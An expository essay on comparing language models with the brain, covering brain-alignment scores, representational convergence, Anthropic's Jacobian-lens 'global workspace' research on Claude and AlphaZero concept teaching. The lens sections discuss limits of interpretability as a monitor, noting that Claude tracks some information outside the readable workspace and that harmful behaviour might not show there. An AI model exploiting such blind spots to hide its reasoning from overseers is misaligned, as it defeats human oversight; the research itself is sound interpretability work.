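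They also tested FastText, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" gets the same list whether the sentence is about a river or a cash machine. FastText predicted brain activity as well as the contextual model or better. In 46 of 416 brain regions, the contextual model's final layer did predict something that its own input layer missed. But a system that can't represent a sentence, let alone reason about one, can match it on the overall score.

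These results seem to conflict with the matching order that Raugel and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the MRI images were taken two seconds apart. A narrator says several words in that time, so a sequence that unfolds within one second would be hard to find in the images. The results may also differ because Raugel and colleagues measured when each layer matched the brain, while Yang and colleagues measured where.

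Guo and colleagues used the same recordings of *The Little Prince* to test how much the score depends on training text. They compared Llama 2, trained on about 90 percent English, with Baichuan2, which has the same design and size but was trained on roughly 55 percent Chinese. The table gives each model's score as a share of the noise ceiling.

| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
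|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 would look far more brain-like than the other model if the comparison used English listeners' brain activity, but Chinese listeners' brain activity would reverse the ranking. Researchers recorded each language at a different institution, and three languages are too few to say much about languages in general. Still, the reversal is hard to explain unless the score depends heavily on how much text in the listener's language the model has processed. The score would then reflect a narrow kind of ability, which wouldn't help anyone judge which of the two models is better at chemistry.

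### Abilities that grow after alignment stops

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured how closely eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, aligned with the brain's language network. They tested each model at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens of text. The language network is a set of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond much more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words.

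Alignment with brain activity rose early in training, along with knowledge of grammar, and then levelled off. The models kept improving on tests of world knowledge, social reasoning and common sense, but those gains were much less closely linked to alignment. Once the models were better than people at predicting the next word, the link between predicting words and matching the brain faded too. Raugel and colleagues found a similar plateau, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring little better than one with 3 billion.

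People with brain damage confined to the language network can lose their language and still do mathematics and reason. Comparing a model with this network therefore leaves out most of the brain regions that people use for hard problems, and we shouldn't expect a model that became much better at algebra to match the network more closely. Ismayilzada and colleagues also looked at regions involved in imagination and in deliberate control, and found that larger models aligned better with the imagination regions. But their volunteers were inventing uses for household objects, so this comparison also used a task that people can do.

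AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that no model had reached the noise ceiling, so a model can surpass people on one measure of language while failing to predict some of the activity in the human language network. Pythia models are small by current standards, and nobody has published a similar training history for a leading model.

### Whether capable networks converge

Networks might still come to resemble one another, and perhaps brains, as they become more capable. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation of the world. They argued that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them, and that large networks are better at finding one that works.

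In one test, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to an image network and their captions to a language model. For each picture, they checked whether the other pictures that the image network represented most similarly also had captions that the language model represented as similar. Better language models agreed more with image networks, although the two kinds of network had never trained together. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that roughly one in six of the most similar pictures matched the most similar captions. Huh and colleagues left open whether the agreement was weak or was strong but obscured by noise.

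Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell showed that a program could learn to translate one text model's representations into another's without any texts that both models had processed. That would be impossible if the two models organised meaning in unrelated ways. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity rise automatically as networks get bigger. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the score for randomly mismatched pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but networks still overlapped to some extent in which items were close neighbours.

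Even complete convergence among networks would not make them similar to people. If networks converge because they are all learning the same facts about the world, they may converge on facts that people have missed. For example, several networks trained like the one that could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina might well come to rely on the same pattern in the photographs. That would make them more similar to one another without making them more similar to an eye doctor.

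### Adding a hundred features that no brain has

Suppose two voxels in a brain region both respond to food and to people in a story. In suitable units, the signal in the first voxel is 2 × food + people, and the signal in the second is food + 3 × people. Model A has two features, one for food and one for people. The fitting procedure finds the weights 2 and 1 for the first voxel and 1 and 3 for the second. If the recordings have no noise, A predicts both signals perfectly and scores 1.

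Model B has the same two features plus a hundred that no brain has. One of them helps B judge whether a chain of amino acids will fold into a stable protein. The fitting procedure gives food and people the same weights as before and gives the other hundred zero weight. B makes the same predictions as A, so it also scores 1, although it can do things that A can't.

In a real study with limited data, some of the hundred weights would not be exactly zero, so B might score slightly lower, though the penalty on large weights limits the effect. Many of the features would also be inactive, so they could not affect the result. *The Little Prince* contains no amino acid sequences, so a feature for protein folding would probably stay close to zero throughout.

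Real models have extra features of this kind. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) points out that language models learn to predict where a line of text will break, which linguists don't usually count as part of knowing a language. The same models still predict activity in the brain's language network. In 2025, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner showed that the similarity score can depend on a small part of a model. They could reduce each image network they studied to fewer than ten dimensions, the ones it had most in common with other networks, with little effect on its similarity to the human brain.

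Researchers also usually report the score of a model's best layer, which doesn't limit what the other layers can contain. In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the layers that best predicted brain activity had the simplest structure. They represented a sentence with few independent patterns, and their representations changed smoothly from word to word. More complicated layers predicted brain activity less well, so a best-layer score would leave them out.

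Representational similarity analysis, by contrast, uses all of a layer's activations at once. A hundred new features would change how different the items are from one another, so B's score could fall. But random noise in the new activations would also lower it. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested a version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and found that its similarity to the brain activity behind the more creative answers was negative. That result alone doesn't show whether the training added or removed abilities.

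### Predicting the model from the brain

Predicting the systems' features from the brain signals, instead of the reverse, would show the difference between A and B. A researcher can work out the values of food and people from the signals in the two voxels, so both of A's features are predictable and A scores 1. Only 2 of B's 102 features are predictable, so B's average score is about 0.02.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar applied this idea to vision in 2025, using recordings from a region of the macaque brain that helps to recognise objects. Many units in image networks were hard to predict from the monkeys' neurons, even when the networks predicted the neurons well. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. Noise affects both monkeys' recordings, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the networks were different. These results suggest that image networks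 represent things that this part of a monkey's brain does not, although another part might.

Raugel and colleagues also predicted language models' activations from human brain activity, but their method was unsuited to finding features that the models have and the brain lacks. Before fitting, they reduced each layer, which in one model has 4,096 activations per token, to the 50 combinations of activations that varied most. A feature that is active on one word in ten thousand adds very little to the variation, so this step would usually remove it.

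Noise is a bigger obstacle in people than in monkeys, because researchers can rarely put electrodes in a human brain. Suppose the brain does represent a certain feature, but the noise in the recording has 24 times the variance of the signal. The best possible correlation between the recording and the feature is then

√(1 / (1 + 24)) = 0.2.

A feature that the brain lacks could also score 0.2 if it tends to occur with something the brain represents. For example, line breaks often come at the ends of sentences, which people notice. So a score of 0.2 could mean either that the brain has the feature and the scanner records it badly, or that the brain doesn't have it.

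Playing the same story 24 times and averaging the recordings would reduce the noise to the level of the signal and raise the best possible correlation to 0.71. With a 95-minute audiobook, that would take 38 hours per person, and people would listen differently by the twentieth time. Averaging also can't recover detail that the scanner never records. Each voxel in the *Little Prince* scans covers about 53 cubic millimetres, enough for more than a million neurons. If the cells that respond to two different features are evenly mixed within a voxel, its signal will be the same for both.

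Even if better recordings revealed a feature that brains lack, that feature might add little to what the model can do. The feature for line breaks, for example, only helps the model lay out text.

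## What Claude's readable workspace shows and what it leaves out

Researchers can also compare a model with the brain without brain recordings, by asking whether the two organise their processing in similar ways. The closest such comparison so far is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), which reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, call up on request and use in silent reasoning. Most of its processing happens outside that set. Human thought seems to work similarly, since people can say what they plan to cook for dinner but not how they keep their balance.

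Researchers have a better chance of spotting reasoning that no person would have thought of if a model does its hardest reasoning in a form they can read as words. But the readable part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, and Claude can do some things without using it.

### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems, such as those for recognising faces or parsing sentences, which work at the same time, mostly separately and without awareness. At any moment a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other systems. Someone who notices a boiling kettle can mention it, remember it or get up and switch it off, because the systems for speech, memory and movement all receive the same information.

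The workspace holds very little, so items compete to enter it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains that when a person is looking for two things in quick succession, the first can keep the second out. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe the version of the theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which nerve cells with long fibres connect distant parts of the cortex. Entry is sudden in this version. About a quarter of a second after a person sees something, activity either spreads widely and sustains itself, which they call ignition, or dies away.

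Nobody designed language models to have a workspace, and they have no separate brain regions for one to connect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested mainly for the functions of a workspace. They checked whether Claude could report the workspace's contents, change them on request, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and whether routine processing could work without them. They took no position on whether Claude has feelings or experiences.

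### The Jacobian lens

The researchers first looked for activation patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

For one prompt, they calculate how a tiny change to the activations at a middle layer would change the activations at the last layer, for the same token and for later ones. They repeat this for 1,000 prompts and average the tables:

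J = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(middle, t),

where h(middle, t) is the list of activations for token t at the chosen layer, and h(last, t′) is the list at the last layer for token t′, which is either t or a later token. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step:

scores = W · norm(Jh).

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the table the model already uses to turn its last activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are a short list of words that h tends to make the model say.

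The averaging determines what the lens can find. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in a text about webs, 0.2 in a text about phobias and 0.1 in a text about old houses. The average is 0.2, so the lens connects that direction with spiders. A push in another direction raises the score by 0.6 in the first text and lowers it by 0.3 in each of the others. Its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it, even though its effect on each text is larger. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives the general rule that the lens favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts.

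The lens gives one direction, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these vectors could probably rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and require positive weights. The J-space is the set of activations these combinations can produce. An activation's readable part is its closest match in the J-space.

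### Swapping one concept for another

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens listed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the Soccer vector with the one for rugby and changed nothing else, Claude answered "Rugby".

This shows that the vector affects what Claude says, but some other representation of rugby might have worked equally well. To test this, the researchers recorded Claude's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about rugby", did the same for other concepts, and subtracted the average over 100 concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which typically contained 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and the rest. Then they repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared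 with 5 percent for the rest.

The result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions by how much they make the model say a word. Silent reasoning is a harder test. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also ran a larger version with 90 prompts of this type.

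| What the researchers swapped | New word among top five answers | Reasoning reached the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 28 percent shows that the rest of the representation also affects reasoning. Most of its effect disappeared when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-space, so later layers probably used it to recompute the concept in the J-space. Swapping the animal took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the number, which suggests that Claude represents the animal before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer directly because the "spider" vector contained a trace of "8".

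Information in a workspace should be available for many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which researchers replaced France with China in Claude's workspace as it answered four questions. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Across the full set of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Claude may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for the words.

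### Doing a sum while copying a sentence

People can think about one thing while doing another, and Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude can do something similar. They asked it to copy out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" at several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens listed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting.

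Across many such trials, a concept almost never appeared unless the prompt mentioned it. When the researchers asked for it, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and larger models generally did better. Asking Claude to ignore a concept also brought it up, though less often. People likewise think about a white bear when told not to.

Claude could keep two simple concepts active at the same token, but it had trouble solving a multi-step sum while also representing something else. So the copying experiment shows that Claude can do a small calculation during an easy task, which people can do too.

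### Removing the workspace

The researchers also tested what Claude could do without the J-space. They deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of middle layers. They kept the vectors for Claude's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletions would disrupt its reasoning rather than just stop it from saying the answer.

Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or near its normal scores on five of fourteen tasks, even when its J-space was deleted across the widest range of layers. These were a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects (MMLU), finding answers in a passage, picking the odd one out, judging whether a text was positive, and judging whether a sentence was grammatical. On seven others, it scored well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model with its J-space intact. Those seven included translation, summarising, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets, and answering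 questions that need two steps of reasoning. Accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to nearly zero.

The remaining two tasks used the same school maths problems. Claude did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what the J-space would have held.

A model could lose most of its ability to combine facts silently and still get a normal score on a multiple-choice exam that developers often use to compare models with human experts. The deletions may have done other damage, because J-lens vectors overlap with one another and with other features. The researchers also deleted random directions for comparison, but later layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, so deleting J-lens vectors would probably cause more disruption whatever they represented.

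### Capacity compared with human working memory

The researchers measured how much the J-space holds by rebuilding activations from more and more J-lens vectors, until another vector improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory, the information a person can keep in mind for a few seconds, at three or four items. Taken at face value, these figures would make Claude's workspace six to eight times the size of a person's.

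But 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of expert reviews that Anthropic invited and published, Patrick Butlin and colleagues point out that a vocabulary can have separate tokens for "dog", "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". After Claude had read only the word "shark", the lens listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

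A later analysis in the paper tried to count ideas. Claude read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers checked which words were among the top 25 in the lens at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far appeared, and that number didn't grow as the list went on. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including words Claude hadn't read yet. Claude was apparently representing the category through the names of its members. When the list changed to a new category, the old words disappeared within a few items.

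| What researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors active at once | about 25 |
| Unrelated words present at any middle layer | about 6 |
| Unrelated words present at a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Items in human working memory | 3 or 4 |

These numbers don't support a claim that Claude's workspace is larger than a person's. They also don't measure quite the same thing, because people in a memory test try to remember the items and then report them, whereas Claude was only reading a list. The lens also misses some concepts, as Butlin and colleagues note, so the real number of ideas in Claude's workspace could be higher.

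Claude's clearer advantage comes from attention, the step that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. When a word drops out of the workspace, the activations Claude computed for it remain available, and later layers can retrieve them almost without loss. Each token also has its own workspace, so a 1,000-token text gives Claude 1,000 workspaces to draw on. A person who hears 80 words will forget most of them within seconds, but a person with a printed list can look back at it. Claude is more like the person with the list, except that it can also look back at its own earlier processing. This ability isn't hidden, since anyone can observe it by asking a model to repeat a long list.

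The brain can think silently for longer than a language model can. Signals in the cortex travel in loops, so a person can develop a thought for minutes without saying anything. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so to think for longer it has to write something down and read it back, which limits how much it can carry from one step to the next. None of these experiments gave people and Claude the same task, so they can't show which workspace is more useful.

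### Dehaene and Naccache's response

Dehaene and Naccache called the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They helped develop the theory it supports, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the first draft of their commentary. They agree that the J-space makes information available to the rest of the network for flexible reasoning, which is one of their two criteria for a conscious machine. They see early signs of the other, self-monitoring.

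Their first reservation is about ignition. The draft they first read had not shown that information enters the J-space all at once, so they proposed a test with stimuli of gradually increasing strength. Anthropic then added such an experiment, blending the input numbers for two countries, say 60 percent France and 40 percent China, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, they jumped to one country or the other.

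That is evidence for a threshold, although no ordinary text would contain such a blend. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The theory also predicts that items compete for space. Claude's arithmetic got worse when it had to keep another concept in mind, but only moderately. *The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes a general way to measure sudden transitions like ignition, which would let researchers compare models of different designs.

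Dehaene and Naccache consider the absence of loops a key difference from the brain, because a model only responds to input and has no activity between prompts. They add that a model's layers and its ability to read back its own output can partly substitute for loops. They also note that Claude lacks episodic memory, a lasting record of its own experiences, because a conversation doesn't change its parameters.

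In one of the tests they suggested, Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the researchers asked it to name either the country or a different one. Deleting the vector for France in the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude wrongly answer "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. This looks very human, because people also need deliberate control to hold back an obvious answer.

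Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about calling this a workspace. They find strong evidence that Claude can report and reason with certain representations, but they aren't convinced that these representations form one connected system. In global workspace theory, a workspace connects separate modules, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't show that Claude has such modules. Butlin and colleagues also argue that the lens selects vectors with large effects on later words, so it isn't surprising that those vectors influence many parts of the network. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the presence of a global workspace in a plain language model as "debated".

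A model can have all the parts of a workspace and barely use them. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a network of 5.9 million parameters with specialised modules, a small shared workspace and a broadcast to every module. When the researchers replaced the broadcast with zeros, two trained versions of the network each still solved all 1,024 test cases. The swaps and deletions in Claude changed its answers, so they are better evidence that it uses its J-space than the structure of the J-space is.

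### Replications on other models

Neel Nanda, who had an early draft of the paper, tried to repeat the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The paper's central claim is that models have a kind of working memory for the intermediate steps of a calculation. Nanda found this persuasive, but the evidence from Qwen was mixed. Swapping a word had only a weak effect on what the model reported, and asking it to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The division between early, middle and late layers was less clear than in Claude.

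Tests of rhyming and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. On questions that need two facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, Qwen may add a general idea of Frenchness to the idea of a capital city, rather than work out "France" and then "Paris". Changing France to China would then also shift the answer directly. Nanda thinks Anthropic's timing results make this explanation unlikely for Claude, but the Qwen experiment doesn't rule it out for Qwen.

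The lens can be built with few prompts, which helps other researchers test it. Nanda used 25 instead of 1,000, and Anthropic found that ten work almost as well. But the quality of the readings varies between models. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, compared the J-lens with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final step to a middle layer without multiplying by J. In two Qwen models, the J-lens picked up an unspoken intermediate fact many layers earlier than the logit lens. It had little advantage in Google's Gemma, and its advantage in Llama was in between.

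The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the method did not replicate on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Small models might have no workspace, or they might have one that the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models and say they don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

### What the lens misses

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in Claude's activations. This doesn't show that the other 90 percent conceals a great deal of ability, because variation doesn't measure importance. Suppose an activation has two components, one spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the other between −1 and 1. The first has 100 times the variance, so it makes up 99 percent of the total. If later layers multiply the first by 0 and the second by 5, the output depends only on the second. *A Mathematical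 Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction the lens selects can explain almost any share of the variation.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the sparse autoencoder features in the unread part, outside the J-space, mostly represented grammar and bookkeeping. These help a model write fluently, but few people would call them unknown abilities.

However, some of the processing that the J-lens doesn't show amounts to a skill. Claude can continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters it has written. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and Claude answered 46. The same replacement now changed its answer to 65. Claude had been tracking the length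 all along, but the number entered the J-space only when someone asked for it.

If a model had learned an unfamiliar skill through long training, the lens might not show it during ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for harmful behaviour. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, although it did reveal unspoken assessments in several safety audits.

The lens also shows very little in roughly the first third of the layers. Those layers may not contain anything Claude could put into words, or they may contain it in a form the lens can't translate. The experiment with blended countries favours the first explanation, because it measured activations without the lens and still found a change at about the layer where the readings become clear.

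Even in the middle layers, the lens can directly show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which a person has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues have a way to extend the lens to phrases, but they think it needs work.

Nanda's experiments with Qwen suggest that what the lens reveals depends on a model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase such as "what does it mean". Nanda and two students noticed that these tokens appeared in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous text, such as a line of verse or the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally explained the pun, but when they pushed its activations away from those tokens, it was more likely to miss the joke and praise the nutritional value of eggs. The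 results are preliminary, because the team chose the test sentences by hand and deleting the tokens' vectors had little effect. Nanda suspects that English-centred models represent the same thing but have no single token through which the lens could reveal it.

The list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to one another. "Dog", "bite" and "man" could come from a story about a dog that bit a man or a man who bit a dog. The lens doesn't show how the model computes a concept either. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers, but the readings don't show how it got from one to the next. An unusual method of multiplication would produce the same three numbers as the method taught in school.

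Gurnee and colleagues report that they couldn't interpret the top words at some positions, and they haven't measured how often this happens. The words might be noise from the averaging, fragments of a concept that has no single token, or something real that the researchers failed to recognise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that most pairs of tokens add little except noise to the average, and proposes keeping only the pairs with the largest effects. If that made most of the strange readings interpretable, the rest would be the best places to look for content that researchers don't yet understand.

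## Whether interpretability could recognise a concept that humans lack

Most interpretability tools describe a network in terms people already have. The J-lens gives a list of words, a probe looks for a property that somebody chose, and researchers label autoencoder features with phrases like "Golden Gate Bridge". If a network used a concept that no person has, a researcher would see a feature that responds to apparently unrelated examples, much as a useless feature does. Some of the J-lens readings that Anthropic's researchers couldn't interpret may reflect such concepts, or they may be noise.

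*Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for concepts that humans lack. It defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description, and calls the search for concepts without such a description underexplored. But it uses "feature" to mean a representation of a human-interpretable concept, so by its definitions a network could have a concept without having a feature for it.

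### Where the filter acts

The first obstacle to recognising a concept that humans lack is that researchers choose what to look for. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes trained for concepts human players use could read many of them accurately from its network. But a probe trained for a human concept can't find concepts that humans lack.

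Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. They think the deeper layers drift toward alien representations. That may be right, but the probes show only that human concepts fade, not what replaces them.

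Unfamiliar concepts can also get lost in automatic labelling. *DECODE* (2026) notes that a typical dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand. Language models label them instead, as GPT-4 did for GPT-2 XL's neurons. They explain each feature from passages that activate it, then test whether the explanation predicts its activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) explained and scored 540 features this way for about $50. At that price, the 34 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $3.1 million.

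A feature can get a low score because it is meaningless, because its explanation is bad, or because it tracks something real that the labeller has no concept of, and the score alone doesn't show which. In 1854, for example, two companies supplied water to the same streets of south London. One drew its water from a sewage-polluted part of the Thames, and the physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among its customers, compared with 37 among the other company's. Suppose a network trained on the death records had a feature for houses that received the polluted water. A labeller who had never thought about water would see addresses scattered seemingly at random along each street, and would probably call the feature noise.

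Unfamiliar concepts can also be given familiar names. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Some features with the same label may differ in ways that affect the network's computation but that nobody has a short phrase for.

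Features without a good label tend to drop out of the analysis, since a chart full of unnamed features doesn't explain much. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that some of their features are not interpretable, and that the automatic labels are best read as hypotheses.

Newer tools remove parts of this process. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it, so the description no longer depends on example passages, though it is still in ordinary language. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) removes the description too. In one test, a judge sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. A judge can pass without being able to name what the other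 passages have in common, but would still fail on the London addresses.

Researchers have mistaken useful features for noise. *MonoQPM* (2026) criticises earlier work for measuring how well features match human concepts, despite robust evidence that networks use very different ones. It cites a 2019 study in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network mistook dogs for cats, though people couldn't see the change. They labelled the altered dogs "cat", did the same with other kinds of object, and trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures. It recognised ordinary photographs of cats far better than chance. The invisible changes contained real information about cats, though many researchers had regarded them as meaningless quirks.

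### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a network's concept without having a name for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lacked and taught some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero combines a network that judges positions and suggests moves with a search that plays out possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was 75 points stronger on chess's Elo rating scale, enough to score about 61 percent against the other. The difference in their choices probably came from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

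For each position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had also considered. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t,

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at one layer after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In other words, v is something the good plan has more of than the bad plan at every step. Many vectors meet this condition, so the researchers added further bad plans that branched off later, and favoured vectors with few non-zero entries. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Nobody had to say what v meant.

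They next checked whether each concept was teachable, and only 2.4 percent of the candidates were. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of the positions illustrating the concept. After training on a small set of those positions, students did better on new ones than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

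To test for novelty, the researchers fed positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. At one late layer, activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the positions varied about equally. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately than the human games' directions did, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both tests.

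This is a reasonable test, but it measures novelty against the games people have played. An idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get a chance to use could count as new.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

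| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had stayed where it was.

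Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved partly because the first round taught them to expect strange, quiet moves. The researchers could rule out a similar explanation for the AI students by training some on random positions, but they had no such control group of grandmasters. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people can learn to play more like AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these 13 particular concepts.

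This work was much easier in chess than it would be elsewhere. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so the researchers could treat its moves as the correct answers and test whether someone had learned a concept that the researchers didn't understand themselves. Centuries of recorded games let them estimate what people already knew. They taught the concepts to world champions, whose understanding of chess was probably close enough to AlphaZero's for them to learn its ideas from a few examples.

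*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test for other machine concepts. A person would question the model, take quizzes it generates, and then predict whether the concept applies to new cases. The model can supply the right answers because it computes the concept. The test would show whether the person had learned the concept, but not whether the concept was worth learning, which in chess can be settled by whether it helps a player win.

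### Inventing words for machine concepts

Been Kim, one of the researchers on the chess study, thinks people will need new words to talk about machine concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. An invented name would remind people that the network's idea of sentiment probably differs from ours.

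Researchers added a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers for that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One such word came to stand for the model's own idea of a good answer, so a person could put it in a prompt and study the output. A follow-up in October 2025 found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that seem to people unrelated to a concept but change a model's behaviour much as the made-up word for that concept does.

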